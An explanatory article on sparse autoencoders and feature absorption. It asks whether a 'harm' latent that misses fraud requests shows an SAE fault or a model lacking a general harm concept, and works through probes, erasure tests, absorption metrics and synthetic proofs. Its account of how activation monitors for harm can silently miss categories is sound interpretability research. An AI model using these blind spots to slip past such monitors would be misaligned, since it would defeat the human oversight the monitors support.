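# Does feature absorption show a fault in sparse autoencoders or a missing value concept in the model?

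## Sparse autoencoders, dense directions and feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls SAEs a core tool of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute, but notes that recent work has cast doubt on their quality compared with simpler methods that learn from labelled examples.

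A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may learn a latent that seems to represent a general concept but fails to activate on some clear examples of it, while a narrower latent activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption. It matters most for concepts such as harm or deception, where people hope to monitor or edit a model through its activations and could miss such a gap. The gap might come from the way the SAE learns, or it might be a sign that the model has no single concept for the SAE to find.

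### Concepts as directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors passing through these layers as the residual stream. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing, and what a layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. Each vector has a few hundred coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

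The individual coordinates are arbitrary. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. So researchers mostly look for concepts in directions, which may involve all the coordinates.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it is true, this search should succeed. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false because, for instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak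 version has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one concept at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset.

They also describe a study in which researchers trained a small model on move records from the board game Othello and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear classifiers for "black piece" and "white piece" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while classifiers for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, which the researchers had tried first. A search for a harm concept could fail for the same reason.

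A model seems to need far more concepts than it has coordinates, and it can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Single neurons then respond to odd mixtures of concepts, which is why SAEs exist. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

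### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. An SAE turns it into a much longer vector $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of $z$ can be exactly zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent "fires" when its entry is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. Every latent $i$ has its own decoder direction $d_i$, and the rebuilt vector is a constant plus the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fired. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Its size is up to whoever trains the SAE: Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of anything from 512 to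 131,072 entries. (They used the neurons of a one-layer model. Much later work applies the same method to the residual stream.)

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many latents could copy its input in many different ways, and its latents need not line up with concepts. The penalty makes the SAE reconstruct each activation vector from a few latents. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one input; a lower L0 means a sparser code. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number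 of the strongest latents.

The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the model goes on to do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues make the second point about their own setup. A person or another language model names a latent afterwards, for example "harmful request", by reading the texts on which it fires and guessing what they have in common.

A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it then adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a latent as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes into it. People use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to push a model towards one. Absorption damages the two differently, so a latent can be a poor detector and still have a good decoder direction.

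### Directions from labelled examples

An SAE learns without labels. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can find a direction for it more directly, by collecting examples with and without the property and fitting a single direction that distinguishes them. This direction is called dense because it may use every coordinate of the residual stream, whereas an SAE latent is one entry in a sparse code.

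There are two common recipes. A linear probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies the activation vector by a weight vector $w$, squashes the result into a probability, and adjusts $w$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The difference in means involves no such fitting. With $H^+$ the activations on positive examples and $H^-$ those on negative ones, it is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

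Either direction, like a latent, assigns a score to any new activation. Researchers often compare such detectors using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off score, but it averages over all the positives, so it can hide a failure concentrated in some of them.

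Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a concept and its use. A probe with high accuracy establishes formation, because it shows that a linear classifier can read the concept from the activations, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information. Testing for use requires changing the activation while the model runs and watching the output. The intervention may add a multiple of the concept's direction, remove the activation's component along it, or set a latent to zero or to some high value. If the output changes as expected for that concept, this is evidence that the model depends on that direction.

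Two directions that detect a concept about equally well can differ widely in how well they steer the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 500 concepts in each test. As detectors, the difference in means and the linear probe were nearly tied, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. Wu and colleagues then steered the model with the same directions and had a language model rate the outputs from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for containing the concept. The difference in means scored 0.239, and the probe scored less than half that, at 0.098. Both scores are low compared with the 0.894 achieved by simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

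SAE latents showed the same gap between detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by their existing names, the average AUROC for detection was 0.695 and the steering score was 0.165. When they used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers a plausible reason: some latents are mainly sensitive to the input and others mainly affect the output, so choosing latents by detection may select the wrong ones for steering. Researchers still disagree about how SAEs rank as steering tools, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform the simple baselines.

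### Absorption and splitting

Absorption requires a pair of concepts in which the narrower one, usually called the child, implies the broader one, called the parent. For example, the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose that the model has a direction $s$ for the letter and a direction $t$ for the word, and that its activation on the token "short" contains both, $s + t$. A person would want the SAE to have a separate latent for each direction, with both firing on "short", but the SAE can reconstruct the same vector with a single latent whose decoder direction is $s + t$. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't fire on "short", which lowers the sparsity penalty because one fewer latent is active. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair of latents in an SAE trained on Gemma 2.

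Absorption leaves the general latent with a good decoder direction, $s$, but its encoder now detects "starts with S, except for *short*". The narrow latent's encoder correctly fires only on "short", but its decoder direction now mixes the word with the letter. Monitoring the general latent therefore misses "short", and setting it to zero changes nothing on that word because it was already at zero. Adding the general latent's decoder direction still pushes the activation towards S. Switching off the narrow latent removes the letter along with the word, an effect that the label "short" doesn't indicate.

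Feature absorption is hard to notice because the general latent looks fine. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the right tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Someone who checks the latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly will see only words beginning with S, not the ones it misses.

Feature splitting, in which several latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one, is different from absorption and milder. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their 512-entry dictionary had one latent for base64, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three that together covered about the same inputs. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The 16,384-entry dictionary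 had many more. The splitting revealed distinctions that the researchers did not know the model made. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with L" concept split into a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l. They did not consider this much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

After a split, a person can reconstruct the parent feature by combining a few latents with sensible boundaries. After absorption, one latent still appears to represent the parent but doesn't activate in some cases. Those cases are covered by narrower latents whose names don't indicate that they include them. Splitting and absorption can also occur together, when none of the latents for a split concept activate on some token where the concept is present.

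### The same gap in a concept of harm

The same pattern could occur with "harmful request" in place of "starts with S" and "fraud" in place of "short". A latent might fire when users ask a chat model for help with building a bomb, poisoning a neighbour or stalking a former partner, so researchers name it "harmful request". But when someone asks for a convincing fake invoice to send to a company's accounts department, that latent does not fire, and a latent for fraud fires instead.

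The latent could miss every case of fraud and still score well on ordinary tests. If fraud made up 5% of the harmful requests in a test set, and the latent fired on all the other harmful requests and on no harmless ones, its AUROC would be 0.975 (counting ties as half).

The parallel with spelling is exact so far, but the two cases differ in what we can assume the model represents. A model that can spell "short" must have the information that it starts with S somewhere. People count fraud as a kind of harm when they sort requests, but the model may not group them the same way. It may have a general harm direction that is also present on the fake invoice, which the SAE has absorbed into the fraud latent. Or it may have separate representations of violence, poison, stalking and fraud, with little in common, in which case "harmful request" was always too broad a name for a latent that covers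 only some of them. The record of which latents fired would be the same in both cases.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAxBench* that a single direction is often enough to steer a model on a yes-or-no concept such as refusal. For concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, they found that richer shapes steered more reliably than a single direction. They did not test harm, and their results do not settle which to expect for it. Harm is a yes-or-no matter when a model has to decide whether to help, but it also covers many very different things.

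The harm latent may fail to fire on fraud because the SAE is at fault or because the model has no general direction for harm. The difference may hardly matter to someone who only wants to detect harmful requests, since a probe trained on enough examples of fraud could catch them in either case. It does matter to someone who wants to edit a model's values, for example by making it give more weight to harm of every kind. If the SAE is at fault, a general direction exists, and the editor needs to find it by some means other than the faulty latent. If the model has no such direction, a better SAE won't find one, and the editor would have to change the model's treatment of violence, poison, stalking and fraud one at a time. The model's treatment of any kind of harm left off that list would not change.

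## Three explanations for a silent latent, and the tests that separate them

In the fake invoice example, the SAE may have merged a general harm direction into its fraud latent, or the model may represent fraud without having a general harm direction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced the same ambiguity when they trained detectors for harmful requests on a Gemma 2 chat model. A dense linear probe was almost perfect, while no single SAE latent could even fit the training examples. They suggested that the model might not represent harmful intent as a fundamental concept, in which case the SAE was working as intended and the probe had combined many concepts. Alternatively, the model might have the concept and the SAE might be bad at learning it. They left the question open and allowed for other hypotheses.

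One of those other hypotheses is that the model has a general concept close to harm but with a different boundary, such as "someone could get physically hurt" or "the kind of request that training taught the model to refuse". A latent for physical danger would be correct to fire on bombs, poison and stalking and stay silent on a fake invoice. The silence would look like a gap only because a person had named the latent "harm". Editing this concept could change how the model treats physical danger in general, but it would not change how the model treats fraud.

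The latent could be silent because the SAE hides a shared harm component, because the model has separate categories with nothing in common, or because the label doesn't match the model's own concept.

### When the label and the concept differ

There is some evidence of mismatched labels even in the spelling task. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples. A human concept is the set of inputs to which people apply a word, and a latent's concept is the set of inputs on which it fires. The two sets may overlap without being equal. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with each letter of the alphabet. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching their letter, and most were too broad.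 The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general these latents tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. The researchers describe the learned concept as roughly "the letter near the start".

In one of these SAEs, the latent for "s near the start" missed 682 tokens that begin with S. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't begin with S. Almost none of the absorbing latents that Zhang and colleagues found had a parent-and-child relation with the letter's latent, and about half the tokens they fired on didn't begin with that letter. In these cases, absorption looks more like a split of the overlapping tokens between two neighbouring concepts.

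However, all these sets come from SAE latents. The SAE could have introduced the odd boundaries, and Gemma might still have a clean "starts with S" direction. The study shows that a latent's name can be systematically wrong, which makes the mismatched label a plausible explanation, but it doesn't establish what concepts the model itself has.

The mismatch can also arise because a human concept joins several model features with "or". Chanin assumes that some concepts are like this, so that "the letter L" might really be "capital L or lowercase L". If the model has only separate categories for violence, poison, stalking and fraud, then "harm" is also such a concept, and the person who wrote the labels supplied the "or".

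### Ten kinds of harm

A small invented example shows which measurements can tell these situations apart. Suppose that there are ten equally common categories of harmful request and that the average activation on harmless requests is zero. Let $p$, $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ and $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$ all be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The average activation for category $i$ is then

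$$h_i = p + c_i \quad \text{(shared case)}, \qquad h_i = d_i \quad \text{(separate case)}.$$

In the shared case every harmful request contains the general component $p$ plus something specific to its category. In the separate case there is only the specific part. (The letter $d$ is deliberate: an SAE that recovered the separate categories perfectly would have these vectors as its decoder directions.)

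Now pool all ten categories and take the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. Since the harmless average is zero, this is just the average of the ten category vectors:

$$w = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} h_i .$$

With $w$ as the detector, each harmful category scores $w \cdot h_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{10} = 1.1$ in the shared case and 0.1 in the separate case. Harmless requests score 0 in both, so a threshold at half the harmful score separates the two groups perfectly in either case. Real activations vary from one request to the next, so we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The AUROC is then practically 1 in the shared case and 0.987 in the separate case, which is too high to suggest that the model has no general concept of harm.

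If the model represents ten kinds of harm in separate directions, a linear probe can still detect harm by putting a little weight on each direction, so that any one of them is enough to raise the score. A probe trained to detect any of ten unrelated topics, such as volcanoes, chess and tax law, would do as well, but that wouldn't show that the model had a single concept covering them all. We therefore can't tell from a pooled probe's high accuracy whether the model has one harm concept or ten.

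### Measurements that differ

The cosine between two categories does distinguish the cases. It measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the shared case, two categories have $p$ in common, so their dot product is 1. Each has a squared length of 2, so the cosine is 0.5. In the separate case, the cosine is 0.

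A related measure is the share of a category's squared length that lies along the pooled direction, which is the square of the cosine between $h_i$ and $w$:

$$\frac{(h_i \cdot w)^2}{\lVert h_i \rVert^2 \, \lVert w \rVert^2} = \frac{1.1^2}{2 \times 1.1} = 0.55 \ \text{(shared)}, \qquad \frac{0.1^2}{1 \times 0.1} = 0.10 \ \text{(separate)}.$$

The separate case gives 0.10 and not 0 because each category makes up a tenth of the average. With $n$ equally common separate categories the share is $1/n$, so a measured share should be compared with $1/n$. With only three categories, for example, the share would be 0.33 even if they had nothing in common.

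The third measurement tests the direction on fraud after training it on the other nine categories. In the shared case, fraud scores 1, close to the training categories' 1.11, because the training direction contains all of $p$. In the separate case, fraud scores 0, the same as a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.5. This test comes closest to what people mean by a general concept, because if a model has a general concept of harm, a harm probe should recognise fraud without being trained on examples of it.

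A real model could lie anywhere between the shared and separate cases. Let a fraction $a$ of each category's squared length be shared, so that $h_i = \sqrt{a}\,p + \sqrt{1-a}\,c_i$. The cosine between categories is then $a$, and the share on the pooled direction is $a + (1-a)/n$. Transfer can be good even when $a$ is small. With $a = 0.1$ and the same noise as before, a probe trained on nine categories still detects the tenth with an AUROC of about 0.94. Good transfer therefore shows that a shared component exists, but not that it is large. In this example, editing harm through that component would act on only a tenth of the squared length of each category's representation.

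Averages can also hide a single category that differs from the rest. Suppose nine categories share $p$ and fraud does not. The average cosine over all pairs is still 0.4, which looks like solid evidence for a general concept, but fraud has a cosine of 0 with every other category and only about 1% of its squared length on the pooled direction. The harm latent's silence on fraud would then accurately reflect the model's geometry. These measurements therefore need to be made separately for each category, especially the one on which the latent is silent.

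### The harmless examples matter too

All of this assumed that harmless requests have an average of zero. In practice, researchers subtract the average of the harmless requests they collected, and a poor choice of requests can create a shared component. In the separate case, suppose the harmless requests are mostly recipes and homework, with an average $b$ of length 1 at right angles to all the harm categories. Subtracting $b$ changes category $i$ from $d_i$ to $d_i - b$. Every category now contains $-b$, so the cosine between any two is 0.5 and the share on the pooled direction is 0.55. Transfer to fraud, the category left out, also works, because fraud requests, like the other harmful requests, don't involve recipes or homework. These results all match the shared case, even though the apparent "general harm component" only reflects the absence of recipes and homework.

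Smith and colleagues found a more mundane version in their own data. Their harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections that differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could detect these differences, so they made the formatting uniform before comparing methods. Matching by topic goes further by pairing each request for a fake invoice with a request for a genuine one and subtracting within the pair. The result is closer to the difference that harm makes to a request about invoices.

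Even then, the shared component may represent alarming vocabulary or the model's readiness to refuse, rather than harm. Smith and colleagues built examples to distinguish these possibilities. They kept the text of a harmful request but asked the model only to count its words, which makes the request harmless while leaving the alarming vocabulary in place. They also wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) and kept the label "harmful" even when the model complied. A direction for alarming words should score high on the word-counting requests, and a direction for refusal should score low on successful jailbreaks. Only a direction for harmful intent should score low on the word-counting requests and high on the successful jailbreaks.

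### Why removing a direction and refitting a probe fails

Another popular test deletes the pooled direction $w$ from every activation and trains a fresh linear probe on what is left. If the new probe does no better than chance, that doesn't show that the model kept its whole concept of harm in that one direction, because the probe should fall to about chance in the separate case as well.

The reason is a theorem from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), a paper on concept erasure, which means editing a representation so that classifiers can no longer detect a chosen concept in it. For a yes-or-no label, the theorem shows that linear classifiers are useless exactly when the average activation on positive examples equals the average on negative examples. "Useless" here means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including squared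 error and the logistic loss that linear probes normally use.

One direction of the proof takes a single line. Let $x$ be an activation, $z$ its label, $\ell$ a loss that is convex in the prediction, and $a \cdot x + b$ any linear predictor. If both classes have the same average $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a \cdot x + b,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(a \cdot \mathbb{E}[x \mid z] + b,\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(a \cdot \mu + b,\, z)\big].$$

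The inequality is Jensen's. A convex function's average output is at least its output at the average input. The right-hand side is the loss from predicting $a \cdot \mu + b$ for every input, so the linear predictor can't beat a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, the activations correlate with the label and an ordinary least-squares fit beats a constant.

Deleting the difference in means makes the two averages equal, whatever the categories look like. In the ten-category example the result is particularly stark. Write $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{d}$ for the averages of the $c_i$ and the $d_i$. After the deletion, category $i$ sits at

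$$c_i - \bar{c} \quad \text{(shared case)}, \qquad d_i - \bar{d} \quad \text{(separate case)}.$$

These are the same arrangement of points with different letters. The deletion removed the information that distinguished the cases, so no analysis of what remains can recover it.

The refitted probe is guaranteed to fail on the edited data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a logistic probe that has reached its optimum on that data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. The paper concludes that this result is no evidence about leakage on new data.

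A researcher may still see an AUROC above 0.5 after the deletion. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average loss, because AUROC depends only on ranking. If we score each leftover activation by $-c_1$ (or $-d_1$), category 1 scores $-0.9$, the other nine categories score $+0.1$, and harmless requests score 0. The harmful average is still zero, as it must be, but without noise nine in ten harmful requests outrank every harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.9. Standard training wouldn't choose this score, because category 1 is so far on the wrong side that it raises the loss as much as the other nine categories lower it.

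Sampling error is a more common reason. The averages match exactly only on the requests used to compute them. He and colleagues show that, after suitable rescaling, the squared difference that remains on new data grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. Smith and colleagues had about 4,000 training examples, and a residual stream can have thousands of coordinates, so the remaining difference may not be small. A probe that beats chance on new requests may be detecting only that difference.

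Information can also survive erasure within subgroups. A study by He and colleagues tried to erase the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung, from hospital chest X-rays. After the erasure, an attack on the whole set was worse at finding tubes than knowing the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, with the ten categories of harm, a linear probe trained only to distinguish fraud from harmless requests would still succeed after the deletion, since fraud remains at a distance of about 0.95 from the harmless average. Because the probe would succeed in both cases, it doesn't fix the test.

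A modified test can separate the two cases by fitting the direction on only nine categories, deleting it, and examining the tenth, fraud. In the shared case, the deletion removes 45% of fraud's squared length, including nine tenths of its general harm component. In the separate case, it removes nothing from fraud. If the deletion changes the model's behaviour on fraud, that is also evidence that the model uses the shared component, and no probe can provide such evidence.

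### Absorption metrics can raise false alarms

Measuring absorption directly may not settle which explanation is right. The metric from Chanin and colleagues counts cases where the main latent is silent, a linear probe still detects the concept, and another latent represents the concept instead. Among other conditions, that latent's decoder direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

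Suppose the model has only the ten separate categories and the SAE has recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. Someone reads the examples on which the violence latent fires, sees a lot of obvious harm, and names the latent "harm". On a fraud request, the "harm" latent is silent, the pooled probe detects harm, and the fraud latent fires. The fraud latent's cosine with the pooled probe is $0.1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, more than twelve times the threshold. The case looks like absorption, although nothing has been absorbed. Dividing harm more finely doesn't help, because with $n$ equal categories the cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which stays above 0.025 until there are 1,600 of them.

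The full metric partly guards against this. Before it counts anything as absorbed, it adds latents to the main group as long as each one raises the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. With ten equal categories, it would include all ten latents and correctly find no absorption. But if fraud makes up only 5% of harmful requests, adding its latent raises F1 from 0.974 to 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent is left out. The metric is therefore most likely to report absorption wrongly for rare kinds of harm, which a person naming latents is also most likely to overlook.

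Chanin and colleagues also require that switching off the absorbing latent changes the model's output. The fraud latent would probably pass, since switching it off removes everything the activation contains about fraud. *SAEBench* replaced this requirement with one that works in late layers, which is that the latent must supply a significant part of the probe's direction. On a fraud request, the fraud latent supplies all of that direction.

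For the word "short", Chanin and colleagues added a better check. They removed the "starts with S" probe direction from the "short" latent and found that switching off what remained no longer had much effect on spelling, so the latent's effect came mostly from its letter component. The same check on a fraud latent would be informative but not decisive. If later layers respond to fraud specifically, the effect should largely survive the removal. If a later layer adds up all ten categories to decide whether to refuse, the effect will vanish even though the categories were separate in the layer the SAE was trained on. The model would then have a general concept of harm, but only in a later layer, and the lack of a harm latent in the SAE would not be an error.

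The table sets out what each explanation predicts, assuming well-matched harmless requests. The numbers are those of the ten-category example.

| Test | Shared component, hidden by the SAE | Separate categories | Label doesn't match the model's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe for harm | AUROC near 1 | AUROC near 1 | Often near 1 |
| Cosine between two categories | 0.5 | 0 | High within the model's concept, low across its boundary |
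| Share of a category's squared length on the pooled direction | 0.55 | 0.10 | Uneven across categories |
| Probe trained on nine categories, tested on the tenth | Detects it | Chance | Depends on which category is left out |
| Fresh linear probe after deleting the difference in means | About chance | About chance | About chance |
| Absorption metric | Positive | Can be positive, especially for rare categories | Can be positive |
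| Alarming words with a harmless purpose | General direction scores low | No general direction to test | General direction may score high |
| Delete a direction fitted on nine categories, watch behaviour on the tenth | Changes, if the model uses the component | Little or no change | Changes only if the tenth falls within the model's concept |

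## Why training for sparsity creates gaps: proofs and synthetic data

If a harm latent fails to fire because of a fault in the SAE, something about training must leave gaps in the latent even though the model has the general direction. This is hard to study in a language model because nobody knows in advance which directions the model uses. With synthetic data, researchers choose the directions, add them together to make artificial activations, and compare what an SAE learns with those directions.

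### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features, each represented by a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. The four directions were at right angles to each other. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the activations and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at strength 1. Each activation was the sum of the directions of the features present. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations. The task was very easy because the directions didn't overlap, the activations had no noise and the SAE had one latent for every feature.

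The SAE recovered all four features exactly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made feature 1 (the child) occur only with feature 0 (the parent), just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Feature 1 still appeared in 5% of activations. The parent's latent kept a perfect decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent still fired in the right places, but its decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. Features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

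The child was present in a fifth of the parent's cases (5% out of 25%), so the parent's latent now missed that fifth. The parent's own direction had not changed.

### What the merger saves

Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's. Two separate latents reconstruct $p + c$ by each firing at strength 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. A merged latent with the unit decoder direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction by firing at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

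(The decoder directions need a fixed length for this comparison to mean anything. Otherwise an SAE could halve its activations, double its decoder vectors, and halve the penalty without changing what it represents.)

No dictionary can do better on this data. If the activations $z_i$ are non-negative, the decoder directions $d_i$ have length 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, the triangle inequality gives

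$$\lVert x \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_i z_i .$$

The L1 penalty on an input is therefore at least the input's length. The absorbed dictionary reaches this minimum on both $p$, where the penalty is 1, and $p + c$, where it is 1.41. The dictionary that a person would want has a penalty of 2 on $p + c$. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda that also finds that the best dictionary for two nested features has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum. Absorption here minimises the loss, so longer training would not remove it.

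In the absorbed dictionary, the two latents never fire together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes this as turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which are stable in an optimal dictionary, whereas nested features generally are not. On this view, absorption is a kind of feature splitting in which one category is "none of the others". A latent labelled "harm" would represent only the kinds of harm that have no latent of their own.

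This result depends on the hierarchy. If the child sometimes occurs alone, the absorbed dictionary can't fully reconstruct it, because making $c$ out of $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $p$ would require a negative activation for $p$, which a ReLU doesn't allow. Its best reconstruction loses half of the child's squared length. In the version with independent features, the child was alone in three quarters of its appearances, and the sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.00003. The error from merging would have been tens of thousands of times larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

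### A path from no absorption to full absorption

An optimum is only relevant if training can get there. The proof by Chanin and colleagues describes a continuous path to it, with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$e_1 = p - \delta c, \quad e_2 = c, \qquad d_1 = p, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p .$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder vectors of the parent's and the child's latents, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder directions. There are two kinds of input to check:

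- On $p$ alone, the parent's latent fires at $e_1 \cdot p = 1$ and the child's at 0. The reconstruction is $p$.
- On $p + c$, the parent's latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child's at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$.

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the penalty on $p + c$ is $2 - \delta$. If parent and child occur together with probability $q$, the average penalty falls at a rate of $q$ as $\delta$ grows. More absorption therefore always lowers the loss, however rare the child is.

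The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which exaggerates the saving: the penalty falls from 2 to 1. With the length fixed at 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty becomes

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 to 1.41. Its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is negative all the way, so the conclusion survives.

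The number of active latents, by contrast, stays at 2 along this path until $\delta$ reaches 1, when the parent's latent stops firing. Limiting the number of active latents therefore doesn't push an SAE steadily towards absorption as L1 does, but the SAE still benefits once absorption is complete. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a batch TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, here an average of two per input. The data had 12 features. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child in 60% of the parent's cases, and each of the other ten features 15% of the time. The SAE showed clear absorption.

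Absorption probably occurred because an average activation contained $0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the budget of 2. Absorbing the parent whenever the child is present saves 0.24 latents per input, lowering the average to 1.90. The experiment therefore shows that a tight budget produces absorption without any L1 penalty, but it does not show whether a looser budget would.

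### Partial absorption and imperfect hierarchies

In a language model, a concept is stronger in some contexts than in others. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, its latent no longer turned off completely when the child was present, an effect they call partial absorption.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
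| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child's latent that includes about 0.78 units of the parent every time it fires. The parent's latent then supplies the remainder, which is 0.22 when the parent is at full strength, 0.12 when it is at 0.90, and nothing when it is at 0.75. So the parent's latent measures only how much of the parent there is beyond what the child's latent already includes. If the parent were harm, a monitor that raised an alarm when the parent's latent passed 0.5 would miss all three cases where the child is present.

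The hierarchy doesn't have to be perfect either. In another run, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent's latent still fired, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When the child appeared alone, its latent fired at 0.95. These values imply that the reconstruction of the child alone included about 0.3 units of the absent parent.

Kinds of harm probably form imperfect hierarchies like this one. For example, an auditor's question about how to spot fake invoices is about fraud but isn't harmful. If a fraud latent had absorbed part of a general harm direction, the SAE's reconstruction of the question's activation would contain some of that direction even though the original activation didn't.

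### Perfect reconstruction without the right features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different account of absorption. Their theory covers SAEs and several related methods. Its basic loss contains only the reconstruction error, and the activation function enforces sparsity. They show that when there are more latents than features, many dictionaries can bring this loss to zero, including some that match none of the true features.

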